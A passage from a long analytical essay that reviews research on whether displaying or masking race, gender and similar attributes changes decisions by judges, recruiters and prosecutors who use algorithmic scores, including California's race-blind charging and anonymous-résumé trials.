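| Judge in a rural county | 90 | 10 | 60% of each group |
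| Judge in a city | 50 | 50 | 40% of each group |

Together, the two judges give lenient bail to 74 of 140 white defendants (53 percent) and 26 of 60 Black defendants (43 percent). The statewide gap is about 10 points, even though neither judge treats the two groups differently.

Albright tested this by allowing each judge to respond to the law differently. The racial difference shrank from 8.0 points to 1.7 and was no longer statistically significant. Allowing for differences between counties instead reduced it to 2.4 points. Megan Stevenson had studied the same law earlier and, according to Albright, similarly found no remaining change in racial disparities after allowing each court circuit to change at its own pace.

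Most of the measured gap therefore seems to come from differences between judges, although the test isn't precise enough to rule out that individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. Before the same judge, the law is estimated to have helped Black defendants 1.7 points less than white defendants, with a standard error of 3.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points less to about 5 points more.

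A gap between judges may also be related to race. Among judges who decided at least 50 cases both before and after the law, those with a 10-point higher share of Black defendants increased lenient bail by 4.1 points less. Albright suggests that recommendations may give judges less political protection in racially mixed places, where voters might be less forgiving of leniency. But the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant after Albright controlled for the county's population, whether it was rural, and several facts about the judge.

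Which explanation is right matters a great deal for the argument about displayed attributes. If judges in some counties are stricter with everybody, hiding a defendant's race would do little to close the gap. It is also unclear how many judges saw the defendant's race. The forms they received listed it at the time, though Kentucky has since removed it. In eight sample calls from 2019, the officials gave the defendant's name and age but not race. A judge who didn't look at the form would have had to guess the defendant's race from the name and the county.

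### When people depart from the score

An experiment can rule out differences between counties. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released. Only some participants saw a risk score. Seeing the score led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants, which Green and Chen call "disparate interactions". Participants also predicted less accurately than the score, even when they could see it.

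Green and Chen's experiment is better evidence than the evidence from Kentucky that people can use a score differently depending on a defendant's race. However, the participants were not judges, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. The experiment was also designed to test the effect of showing the score, not the effect of showing race.

Unequal use of a score might be justified if people had good reasons for departing from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines the quality of judges' reasons in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. According to the paper's 2023 version, judges there received a report that gave each defendant a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software didn't use race, but the report showed it, so the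 setting closely resembles the arrangement in the argument about displayed attributes.

A judge who jails more people than the software recommends may simply be more cautious, so counting disagreements wouldn't reveal how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the software at the same rate of release. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 70 percent with the lowest scores. For each judge *j*, the measure is

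Δ*M*_j = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the software would have released.

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A cautious judge who ranks defendants exactly as the software does will have a difference of zero. A positive difference means her own judgment made the results worse.

The software would have released some defendants whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court's more or less random assignment of cases, which gave the judges similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, three judges released 80, 90 and 95 percent, and that 14, 15 and 15.5 percent of those they released went on to commit misconduct. Extending the trend gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16 percent if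 everybody below that score were released.

On average, judges' overrides of the software's recommendations raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The 10 percent who did better than the software had about as much experience as the other judges but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

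The two groups of judges overrode the software about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the information the software used. The researchers therefore think the difference in accuracy came from how judges used information the software didn't have. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in their results.

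The researchers also asked judges which factors mattered to them when they required money for bail. The less accurate judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the more accurate ones on mental health, drug use and financial resources. Judges' willingness to say so is surprising, because the law let them consider a characteristic only if it was relevant to the risk of misconduct. But people's stated reasons may not match what they do, and the survey doesn't show that considering race made the less accurate judges' decisions worse.

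The 2022 version compares how judges treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same real risk. This avoids the problem that defendants with equal scores may pose different risks, but it depends on the estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges made the racial disparity in release larger than it would have been under the software. The more accurate judges generally made it smaller, but did not eliminate it. This is evidence that the less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness, since they did worse on both.

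Most judges in this city had information that the software lacked, but used it badly. This weakens the most obvious defence of a gap at equal scores, which is that reviewers know something the software doesn't. A minority used the information well, which is a reason not to make every judge follow the software, since that would also stop these judges from making more accurate and more equal decisions. It is unknown whether the other judges would have done better without seeing race, because all of them saw it in the report.

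## Experiments that change what the reviewer sees

An experiment can supply decisions by reviewers who did not see the attribute, which the bail records lack. Researchers use the same cases, files and scores for all reviewers, and choose at random which reviewers also see the attribute. If the two groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, showing the attribute caused the difference.

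### Hiding an attribute and swapping it

For members of group A, the display effect is

display(A) = Pr(adverse decision | A shown) − Pr(adverse decision | A hidden),

with identical files and scores on both sides. In the earlier marketplace example, the display effect was 6 percentage points for sellers from the first country and zero for those from the second, so the gap widened. If showing nationality had made reviewers 6 points harsher on everybody, the gap would have stayed the same.

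Researchers often swap the attribute instead of hiding it. They put a different name or photograph on the same file and measure

swap(A, B) = Pr(adverse decision | shown as A) − Pr(adverse decision | shown as B).

Audit studies use this method. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) explains that if two candidates differ only in gender or race and decision-makers treat them differently, only that difference can explain the treatment. When A and B are identical once the attribute is hidden, swap(A, B) equals display(A) − display(B).

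A swap therefore can't be used to predict what hiding the attribute would do. Suppose 50 of 100 reviewers would suspend a certain shop if they couldn't see the owner's nationality. If 56 suspend it when the owner appears to come from country A, and 50 when he appears to come from country B, the swap effect is 6 points and showing nationality hurts sellers from A. If the figures are 50 and 44, the swap effect is still 6 points, but showing nationality only helps sellers from B. Hiding it would then lead to more suspensions of sellers from B without reducing suspensions of sellers from A.

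Even when an attribute is hidden, reviewers form some idea of it. They may guess nationality from a name, assume the seller is typical, or wonder why a box is empty.

### Race labels and photographs

In a study published in 2018, Dressel and Farid tested whether showing a defendant's race changes people's predictions of reoffending. According to Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020) in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Dressel and Farid asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each of 1,000 real defendants would commit a crime within two years. The defendants came from the Florida records that ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS. Each worker read 50 short descriptions, which gave the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. Only one of the two versions of the text also stated the defendant's race. Dressel and Farid found no significant difference between the versions and concluded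 that including race affected neither the accuracy nor the fairness of the answers.

The workers may have ignored race, or they may have overlooked one word in a paragraph. Mallari and colleagues made race harder to miss by adding photographs from a research database, matched to each defendant's age, race and gender. They recruited 1,600 workers, 400 for each of four conditions, and paid each worker $1.50, plus $5 if at least 65 percent of their answers were right. The table shows the share of defendants whom workers expected to reoffend.

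| | No race | Label | Photo | Label and photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 54.7% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 53.1% |
| Men | 52.4% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 52.2% |
| Women | 56.6% | 57.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| Women judging Black defendants | 63.3% | 62.9% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| Women judging white defendants | 49.3% | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.8% |

Neither the label nor the photo had a detectable effect alone, but together they lowered predictions by a statistically significant 1.6 points. This shift towards leniency came from women judging Black defendants, whereas the researchers had expected racial cues to make workers harsher on Black defendants. Accuracy did not change. Workers wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.7 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 48.6 percent, and missed 30.0 percent of those who did, up from 28.3 percent.

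A second study both hid and swapped the defendants' race. Another 1,600 workers judged 20 defendants three times each, in mixed order: once as white, once as Black, and once with no race and an icon reading "Image Unavailable". They expected reoffending in 55.0 percent of the white versions, 54.0 percent of the Black versions and 53.4 percent of the versions without race. The display effect was therefore 1.6 points for white defendants and 0.6 points for Black defendants. The swap effect was the difference between the two, one point in favour of Black defendants. Women again accounted for most of that difference.

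Both studies found that workers were a little more lenient towards Black defendants when they could see race clearly, but their results differ on whether showing race makes people harsher or milder overall. Mallari and colleagues point to two changes that may explain the difference. When race was hidden in the first study, workers saw only text and never saw a face. When it was hidden in the second, they saw an empty frame in between dozens of faces. If that is the explanation, the effect of showing an attribute depends on what reviewers see when it is hidden, and a marketplace that deletes nationality from its screen could get a different result from one that leaves a box marked "withheld".

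None of these workers saw an algorithmic score, so the experiments test only whether reviewers respond to a displayed attribute. The workers also weren't judges, and their answers had no consequences for the defendants.

### Names with and without a score

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested a setup much closer to the one in de Laat's argument. They advertised a real job for a web developer and recruited 507 people from the American technology industry to rate the applicants from 0 to 100. About 84 percent of them had been involved in hiring. Each rated two men and two women, knowing that the ratings would help decide who went on to the next stage. All read the applicants' interview answers and a short profile. One group also saw first names, a second did not, and a third saw first names and a score from a commercial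 AI tool.

Evaluators who saw names gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6, a gap of 0.15 standard deviations. Evaluators who didn't see names rated men and women equally. This is good evidence of a display effect among experienced people making a decision that mattered. The gap was widest at the top of the ratings, where employers look first. When names were shown, men were 7.7 percentage points more likely than women to be in the top tenth.

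Among evaluators who saw both names and AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant. The tool had scored men and women about equally, at 30 and 32. Avery and colleagues conclude that the score closed the gap, but the evidence for average ratings is weak. After adjusting for the applicants' backgrounds, women were 3.0 points behind without the score and 0.4 behind with it. That 2.6-point difference has a standard error of about 2.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger at the 90th percentile of ratings, where women were 3.0 points behind without the score and 4.6 ahead with it.

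Plain averaging could account for the smaller gap. The average rating fell from 73 to 56 when evaluators saw the AI scores, which averaged 31, as it would if they gave the score about 40 percent of the weight and their own opinion 60 percent. Applying the same weights to the gap gives 0.6 × 2.9 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.9 points, close to the observed 1.1. On this reading, evaluators reacted to names just as before, but their reaction counted for less in the final rating, and the gap would not shrink for a reviewer who ignored the score.

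| Gap in favour of men | No score | AI score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Names hidden | None | Not tested |

No evaluators saw the score without names, and de Laat's argument depends most on that condition. Without it, we cannot tell whether the remaining 1.1 points came from the names, from other differences between the applicants, or from chance.

### Varying the advice while the attribute stays visible

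Several experiments show the attribute to every participant and vary the automated help, as *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* did with gender. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these with professionals, the hiring and lending experiment that the EDPS cites. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. Then 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The screen showed gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The professionals earned a few euros, depending on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

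A third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" model that used neither. Those working alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those advised by the fair model, but their bias by nationality was not reduced. Those advised by the generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women.

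Professionals gave little weight to either model's advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following the advice.

The professionals had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups, so an attribute-blind score did not stop people from acting on the gender and nationality they could see. This supports the argument about displayed attributes, but everyone saw gender and nationality, so the experiment can't show what hiding them would have changed. Removing the two attributes also lowered the models' accuracy from about 91 percent to 84.5, which suggests that the attributes carried some real information about performance on these tasks. A professional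 who considered them may sometimes have been correcting the fair model's errors.

The choice of model also affects reviewers' accuracy and bias. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, gave online workers eight real biographies and asked them to pick out the people in one occupation, for example the four surgeons in a set that also included four physicians. The researchers measured bias by comparing how often workers correctly picked women and men. Workers without help found 61 percent of the surgeons. They found 68 percent with help from a neural network that found 89 percent by itself, and 74 percent with help from a simpler word-counting model that found 82 percent. Some models reduced the workers' gender bias and others increased it. Where people followed an accurate model less closely, they made more mistakes but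 were less biased.

In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, child-protection caseworkers without an algorithm selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. The disparity was smaller when caseworkers had the algorithm, and also smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. This suggests that human discretion does not always add bias to a score. But the researchers varied whether caseworkers had the algorithm, not what they could see about a child's race.

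In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal, which hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender from them during searches. Across 58,765 vacancies, recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than those of the portal's recommendation software. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for themselves. Recruiters decided when to consult the software, so the vacancies may have differed in other ways. The comparison is still a useful warning against attributing every gap to an attribute that reviewers can see. These recruiters could not see gender, so any imbalance in whom they contacted had to come from something else in the files.

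### Changing the order, or the number of candidates

A designer who can't remove an attribute may be able to show it later. The attention model of Bartoš and colleagues implied that an attribute does less harm if reviewers learn of it late, and Ma and Gajos (2022), in *Not Just a Preference*, tested this on a simulated dating website. Their 1,907 unpaid volunteers each judged 15 invented profiles, five Asian, five Black and five white, with photographs that other people had rated about equally attractive. The usual layout began with the name and photo, while the reversed layout began with the person's answers to questions such as whether they enjoyed camping, and put the name and photo last.

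The researchers paired Black and white profiles that matched the participant's stated wishes equally well. They scored each pair 1 if the participant liked only the white profile, −1 if the participant liked only the Black one, and 0 otherwise. Among the 1,338 people who said that race had not been important to them, the average was 0.043 in the usual layout and 0.012 in the reversed one. Per 100 pairs, participants liked only the white profile about four more times than only the Black one in the usual layout, and about one more time in the reversed layout. The paper's percentages for the usual layout imply a difference of ten, which does not match its own average. The change came from men, whose average fell from 0.09 to 0.03. Women showed no bias on average in either layout.

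This result is encouraging but tentative. A third layout, which combined the reversed order with a chance to reconsider after seeing a match score, averaged 0.04, no better than the usual layout. The volunteers also answered the question about race after they finished, so the layout could have influenced who claimed to be indifferent.

Some volunteers saw the match score beside the photo from the start. The score depended only on the answers, so race played no part in it, but seeing it made no detectable difference to the volunteers' bias. In the hiring experiment, evaluators moved their ratings towards the AI score, perhaps because they believed there was a right answer that the score could approximate. Ma and Gajos point out that decisions on a dating website have no right answer.

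The number of candidates on the screen may also affect bias. In *Race, Gender and Beauty*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 206 online workers to hire people for a maths task, with photographs always on display and a bonus of up to $5 for hiring well. Workers chose Black candidates about 7 percent less often than white ones when two candidates were on the screen, and about 25 percent less often when there were eight. Only the second gap was statistically significant, and with so few participants, the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

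Leung and colleagues also report that showing each candidate's result on an easier test erased the racial differences. Their estimates support this for Asian candidates, who lost a large advantage over white candidates, but not for Black candidates. Workers who saw no test results chose Black and white candidates about equally often, while those who saw individual results chose Black candidates about 16 percent less often. That figure was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that a difference had disappeared.

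The same workers hired women 61 percent more often than men, although most of those who associated maths with one gender associated it with men. The researchers suspect that participants thought the study was about gender bias and overcorrected. A similar reaction could explain the leniency towards Black defendants in the reoffending studies, and it is a problem for any experiment whose purpose participants can guess. Reviewers who handle hundreds of ordinary cases have less reason to check their own decisions for bias.

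A reviewer's response may also depend on who else is on the list. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had more than 4,900 online workers rank the best four of eight candidates to recommend to a friend, without showing them a score. The researchers swapped names and pronouns at random and varied the proportion of women. Balancing the list corrected the bias in some professions. For nannies and for obstetricians and gynaecologists, a preference for one gender persisted even when the other greatly outnumbered it on the list, so redesigning the list will not help much in such cases.

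### When software takes the reviewer's place

Display tests are easier in one respect when a language model reads the file and makes the decision that a moderator or recruiter used to make. Researchers can run the model on a file with the name, and again in a fresh session without it, and nothing carries over between runs. Mallari and colleagues had to hope that their workers would not recognise a defendant the third time. Hiding an attribute is no easier with a model, since pronouns or hobbies may still reveal gender after somebody deletes the name.

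Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, describe the evidence on bias in AI résumé screening as mixed. In their field experiment, professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assessed the same 1,019 interviews for real technology jobs. Shortlists based on the tool's scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more people from underrepresented racial minorities than shortlists based on the recruiters' assessments. The tool's scores were also generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' job-market success a year later. But the experiment did not vary what the recruiters saw, so they may have ranked women lower because of their gender or because they valued different things in the answers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, recommends randomised interfaces and blind baselines for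 studying why people and language models disagree.

### The size and direction of the effects

Where these experiments isolate the effect of showing an attribute, it is small. Showing race changed predictions of reoffending by one or two percentage points, and showing first names put women at a disadvantage of 0.15 standard deviations. The gap between registered and unregistered Wikipedia editors was 9 to 18 points for edits without a flag. This comparison is rough because having an account is a different kind of attribute from race, and online workers are not moderators. Still, it suggests that showing the attribute is unlikely to be the only cause of a large gap at equal scores.

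The direction of the effect is not predictable either. Showing names hurt women in the technology industry, while showing labels and photographs together helped Black defendants. Hiding an attribute could therefore leave a disadvantaged group worse off.

Detecting small effects requires many decisions. If reviewers decide against about half of all cases, an experiment needs roughly 9,800 independent decisions with the attribute shown and 9,800 with it hidden to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a display effect of 2 points. Testing whether a score changes the display effect by 2 points requires four groups, one for each cell of the table above, with about 19,600 decisions in each.

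*Better Together* (2025) used a similar design in recruitment. It randomly divided 1,108 applicants for engineering jobs into two groups. Recruiters saw a report from an AI interview for one group but not for the other, and no recruiter handled both. The managers who later interviewed the shortlisted applicants did not see the reports or know which group an applicant was in. Varying the applicant's name as well as the report would fill all four cells of the design, and assigning different recruiters to each version would avoid the mixture of screens that may have confused the results of the second reoffending study. Few laboratories could recruit enough experienced reviewers, but a large platform or agency could run the experiment by varying its own screens.

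## Hiding the attribute: methods, leaks and side effects

Masking means removing an attribute, and sometimes its proxies too, from what the reviewer sees. In an experiment, researchers can do this by leaving a line out of a profile they wrote themselves. Masking is harder for organisations because they work with files that other people wrote for other purposes. A police report, for example, can make a suspect's race obvious without stating it.

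### Fields, free text and proxies

The simplest method is to remove the field. The marketplace could delete the nationality line from its screen, much as the Danish job portal did with candidates' personal details. This is easy and reliable, but it only helps if the attribute appears nowhere else. A seller's shop description may mention a family workshop in Porto, which suggests the seller is Portuguese.

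Redacting free text handles such cases by removing or replacing the words that state the attribute. This requires some understanding of language, because "Will" can be a name or a verb, and "black" can describe a person or an object (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*).

The most thorough masking also removes proxies, such as a seller's address, telephone prefix or currency, but the reviewer then starts to lose information she needs. An address that may hint at nationality may also show that twelve suspicious shops share one flat.

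A single proxy can reveal a lot about a hidden attribute. Suppose 30 percent of sellers belong to a group, and 60 percent of the group and 10 percent of other sellers live in one neighbourhood. Out of 1,000 sellers, 300 belong to the group, and 180 of them live in the neighbourhood, along with 70 of the other 700. If the screen hides group membership but shows the neighbourhood, a reviewer who sees that a seller lives there can raise her estimate that the seller belongs to the group from 30 percent to 180/250, or 72 percent. If the seller lives elsewhere, she can lower it to 120/750, or 16 percent.

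The effect of masking depends on how she acts on her guesses. Suppose she is 10 percentage points more likely to suspend people she knows to be in the group, and that when she is unsure, this increase is proportional to her estimate of the chance that they are. She will then be 7.2 points more likely to suspend anybody in the neighbourhood and 1.6 points more likely to suspend anybody else. The average increase is 5.0 points for group members and 2.2 for other sellers, so masking has reduced the gap from 10 points to 2.8. But the 70 outsiders who live in the neighbourhood, who faced no increase before masking, now face one of 7.2 points.

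If the marketplace hides the neighbourhood too, she thinks every seller is 30 percent likely to belong to the group and is 3 points harsher on all of them. The gap disappears, but she suspends as many people as before. Walia and colleagues similarly worry that where most arrestees come from a disadvantaged group, a prosecutor reading a masked report may assume that this suspect does too, and penalise everyone equally. A reviewer who stops thinking about the group once she can't see it wouldn't add this penalty, but we can't tell from arithmetic which kind of reviewer is more common.

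### Race-blind charging in California

The largest attempt at masking in criminal justice targets prosecutors' decisions to charge or dismiss a case, which rest largely on written police reports. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) describe software they built for a large American district attorney's office. It masked names, nicknames, locations, explicit mentions of race, and some physical descriptions, such as hair and eye colour. It also masked police officers' names, because prosecutors may remember where an officer is stationed.

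The researchers also changed the order of work. A prosecutor first read only the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision. She then opened the full file, including the original report, and made the final decision. If the two differed, she had to explain the change in writing. The procedure therefore hid race only until she had recorded her preliminary decision.

Prosecutors need the second stage because photographs and video can contain essential evidence and would be impractical to redact. The unredacted material makes the record harder to interpret, because a prosecutor who switches from "dismiss" to "charge" may be reacting to the suspect's race or to footage of the crime.

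In 2022 California passed a law, now section 741 of its Penal Code, that required a similar procedure across the state from January 2025. Under the guidelines summarised in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024), a prosecutor first reviews masked police reports and criminal histories and decides only whether to file any charges. The same prosecutor then does the ordinary review with all the evidence. Whoever redacts the file must have no part in charging the case. Offices can exclude certain crimes, and they must record the reason whenever they can't put a case through the masked review.

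Counties adopted race-blind charging unevenly. Los Angeles prosecutors planned to build the procedure into their computer systems around the start of March 2025 (Katz, 2025, *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*). The San Bernardino County District Attorney started with cases from a single police agency. When Walia and colleagues asked all 58 counties in early 2025, 29 said they used bc2, a free tool the researchers had developed, 17 used something else, five said they were not complying, and seven did not reply. Prosecutors used bc2 to review at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

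The tool converts a report to text, finds the narrative and has a language model replace clues to race with placeholders such as "Victim 3". The law requires only the removal of "direct means" of identifying race, which in practice covers mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names and skin colour. The developers also chose to remove locations, hair colour and eye colour.

### Testing what a masked report gives away

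Someone checking a masked file can look for anything the software should have removed and test whether a reader can still guess the attribute from what is left.

Walia and colleagues tested redaction on 1,067 police reports obtained through public records requests. A second, more capable language model searched the redacted narratives for missed items, and the researchers corrected its results using a sample checked by people. Redaction reduced the share of narratives containing information the law requires to be removed from 98.2 percent to 3.3 percent. This is a strict standard, because one missed name in a 10,000-word report counts as a failure.

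The first version of bc2 left at least some of the information it was meant to remove, counting locations, in 30.0 percent of narratives, compared with 6.7 percent for the latest version. It missed police shorthand, such as "B/M" for a black man, and passages in foreign languages. The real improvement may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers used the same reports to find the errors and to measure the result. General-purpose privacy software was not an adequate substitute, as OpenAI's Privacy Filter left at least one name in two-thirds of the narratives.

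Even perfect redaction would not guarantee that nobody could guess the hidden attribute. In the earlier project, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues gave masked reports to an expert annotator and asked how likely it was that each case involved a Black person. They scored the guesses by AUC, the same measure researchers used to rate the pretrial tools. Here, AUC is the chance that the annotator assigns a higher probability to a report that involves a Black person than to one that doesn't.

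On this scale, the neighbourhood in the marketplace example would score 0.75. If one seller is from the group and the other is not, a reviewer who goes by address identifies the group member correctly in 54 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.9) and incorrectly in 4 percent (0.4 × 0.1). In the other 42 percent, both sellers live in the neighbourhood or neither does, so the reviewer has to guess and is right half the time, which adds 21 percentage points and brings the total to 75 percent.

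The annotator scored 0.70. A prosecutor can't decide a case without knowing the alleged offences, and a model that knew only those scored 0.63, so the researchers treat something near 0.63, rather than 0.5, as the practical limit of masking. But one annotator is weak evidence for this, and a prosecutor who has worked in the same county for twenty years might guess better.

Having lawyers guess the race in thousands of reports would be expensive, so Walia and colleagues used a language model. For each of 1,445 reports, the model rated how strongly each kind of clue, from names to vehicles to housing, suggested that the arrestee was not white. A statistical model then predicted the recorded race from these ratings. To imitate different redaction rules, the researchers removed the ratings for the clues each rule would hide. They compared reports only within the same county, because prosecutors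 already know which county they work in.

| What a prosecutor could still see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| What California's rules leave | 0.702 |
| What bc2 leaves | 0.627 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offences | 0.529 |

A report that fully complies with the law therefore still reveals a good deal about race. bc2 eliminates about 43 percent of the remaining signal, measured from the 0.529 baseline set by basic facts, by removing locations and more physical details. Before masking, the model predicted the race of 532 arrestees with at least 90 percent confidence, and it would still have done so for about a third of them after bc2.

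These figures are based on the assumption that the software removes everything it targets. The figures for leaks may also be too high, because the model apparently rated each clue while reading the whole report, so a stated race could have influenced its rating of the suspect's clothes or car. The figures also don't show what prosecutors infer, since a language model may be better or worse at guessing than prosecutors are.

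Some of the remaining clues are left in on purpose. If a victim is quoted speaking African-American Vernacular English, the researchers think the prosecutor should usually see the exact words. Rewriting them would hide a clue to race but also change the evidence.

### Whether masking changed charging decisions

In the original project, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found similar charging rates for masked and unmasked cases, both overall and for each racial group. But they had also found little sign that prosecutors in that office treated races differently before masking, so masking had little bias to correct. The result is therefore little evidence of how masking would work in an office where prosecutors are biased.

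A randomised trial should be more informative. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), the trial's registration, planned for about 49,000 cases in five offices. A computer would assign 34,380 to the two-stage procedure and the rest to ordinary review. The main question was whether masking narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. The researchers calculated that they would have an 81 percent chance of detecting an effect if the difference was 2.75 percentage points and masking removed nine-tenths of it. If masking removed only half, the chance would be roughly one in three on the same assumptions.

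They also planned to look for side effects. Prosecutors who never see a name or a neighbourhood might lose empathy and charge more people of every race. They might also choose the preliminary decision they were least likely to have to reverse. In Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, Chohlas-Wood describes his "nightmare scenario" as a well-intentioned policy that makes things worse.

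Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently concluded, but they gave no results. The trial tested a package that includes masking, an early commitment and a duty to explain changes, so a narrower gap would be good news for California but would not show which part was responsible.

### Résumés without names

Employers have tried masking for longer, and it backfired in one of the best-designed trials. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French programme in which the public employment service removed names from résumés. Firms chose whether to take part, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to receive anonymous or ordinary résumés. Firms that received anonymous ones became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

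One of the two reasons the researchers give is that anonymity prevented recruiters from making allowances. A recruiter might take 20 points off an application for a two-year gap in employment, but only 8 if the applicant belongs to a minority that other employers often turn away. A minority applicant who would have scored 80 without the gap then gets 72. If his résumé is anonymous, the recruiter takes off the full 20 points, and his score of 60 falls below an interview cut-off of 65. In this case the display effect favours the minority, and hiding the attribute removes the benefit.

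The other reason is that the firms had volunteered. Firms that already treated minority applicants well had little to fear from the programme, while those that discriminated could stay out. Behaghel and colleagues provide strong evidence about voluntary schemes, but a compulsory one would also reach employers who react with hostility to a foreign name. Their result is not universal, either. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research in which anonymous résumés brought more interviews for women and minorities, although the benefit disappeared at the interview, where employers could see the candidates.

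### Hiding a criminal record and leaving the name

American "ban the box" policies stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They hide a relevant fact about the individual rather than the person's group membership. One aim is to help black men, who disproportionately have records.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box policies took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively black name and whether he had a criminal record. Employers who asked about criminal records were 63 percent more likely to call an applicant without a record than one with a record.

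Before companies had to remove the question about criminal records, white applicants to those companies received 7 percent more callbacks than similar black applicants. Afterwards they received 43 percent more. Employers could no longer see who had a record and seem to have guessed from race. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated the racial difference in felony conviction rates.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an employer who can't ask about records calls applicants at a rate between his rates for those with and without a record, depending on how likely he thinks a record is. For the gap to widen from 7 to 43 percent, he would have to believe that about 65 percent of the black applicants and none of the white applicants had a record. The 65 percent is only a guide, because employers who call only the few applicants above a strict cut-off could produce the same gap with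 less extreme beliefs.

Findings on overall employment differ about who benefits from ban-the-box policies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, the economist Jennifer Doleac found that black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have a job after the policies took effect. Shoag and Veuger concluded that the policies helped low-skilled African American workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have convictions.

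The field experiment shows that the effect of displaying an attribute depends on what else is on the screen. If the marketplace hid buyers' complaints because they seemed prejudicial but kept showing nationality, an honest seller from a distrusted country would lose the evidence that set him apart. The attention model of Bartoš and colleagues suggests the same, because reviewers rely more on the group average when a file contains less information.

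### Blind removals in child welfare

American child welfare agencies have tried masking when deciding whether to take a child from its parents. In a "blind removal" meeting, a committee considers a case without learning the family's race, name or neighbourhood. The caseworker who investigated the family usually presents the case.

The idea spread after reports from Nassau County, New York. In a popular TED talk, the scholar Jessica Pryce said that the Black share of children entering foster care there had fallen from 57 to 21 percent over five years. Child Welfare Monitor's *Flying blind*, a commentator's account of the episode, says these figures were wrong.

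*The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, by Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, was the first quantitative study of the reform. It focused on Kent County, Michigan, which adopted the reform in 2019, and found no evidence that it reduced racial disparities in removals. Their explanation is that most of the disparity arises before the removal decision. Black children are much more likely than white children to be investigated, and investigators then remove similar proportions of each group.

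Suppose an agency investigates 200 of 1,000 Black children and 100 of 1,000 white children, and removes 5 percent of each group it investigates. Ten Black children and five white children enter foster care. A committee that has no way of knowing the children's race, but keeps to the same 5 percent, will remove the same numbers. To change the totals, the agency would have to change who reports families or which reports it investigates.

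But equal removal rates don't prove that investigators are fair. If neighbours and teachers report Black families on weaker grounds, the Black children under investigation will be safer on average than the white children, and a fair investigator would remove a smaller share of them. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that Black children enter foster care more often than comparable white children. Bias at the removal stage may therefore be larger than the Kent County study suggests, though this doesn't show that blind meetings would eliminate it.

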